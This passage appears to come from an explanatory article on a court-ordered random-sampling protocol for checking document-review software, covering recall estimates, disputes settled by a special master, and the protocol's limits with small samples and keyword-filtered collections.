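The company must give the other side the verdicts, the recall estimate and copies of any relevant documents the sample uncovered, except legally privileged ones. If the two sides can't agree on whether the review is complete, a neutral expert working for the court, called a special master, decides. Unlike U.S. Bank's managers, who could end their tests and keep the results from regulators, a company under this order can't stop the testing or withhold the results.

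### How the protocol differs from a borderline review

The protocol samples from everything the software excluded, so it can reveal misses that a borderline review can't, but it gives little information about the cutoff. In a random sample of 2,000 unflagged messages from the invented service, only about 20 would have scored between 0.7 and 0.8, too few to show whether to lower the cutoff to 0.7.

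A sample of 2,000 may also be too small when harm is very rare. At the invented service, estimated recall would be 81% if the sample contained three harmful messages and 62% if it contained eight. Chance alone could therefore put the estimate for the same system above or below the court's 70% to 80% range.

The protocol can't find relevant documents that the company removed before the review began. Companies may narrow a collection with keywords, dates and other filters, and the protocol assumes that the remaining collection is complete. If an important email used a code word that wasn't on the keyword list, it couldn't appear in any of the samples. The company's own lawyer also judges the 3,000 documents. The other side receives the missed documents that this lawyer calls relevant, but the order doesn't require the company to hand over those the lawyer calls irrelevant, so a mistake there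 could go unnoticed.
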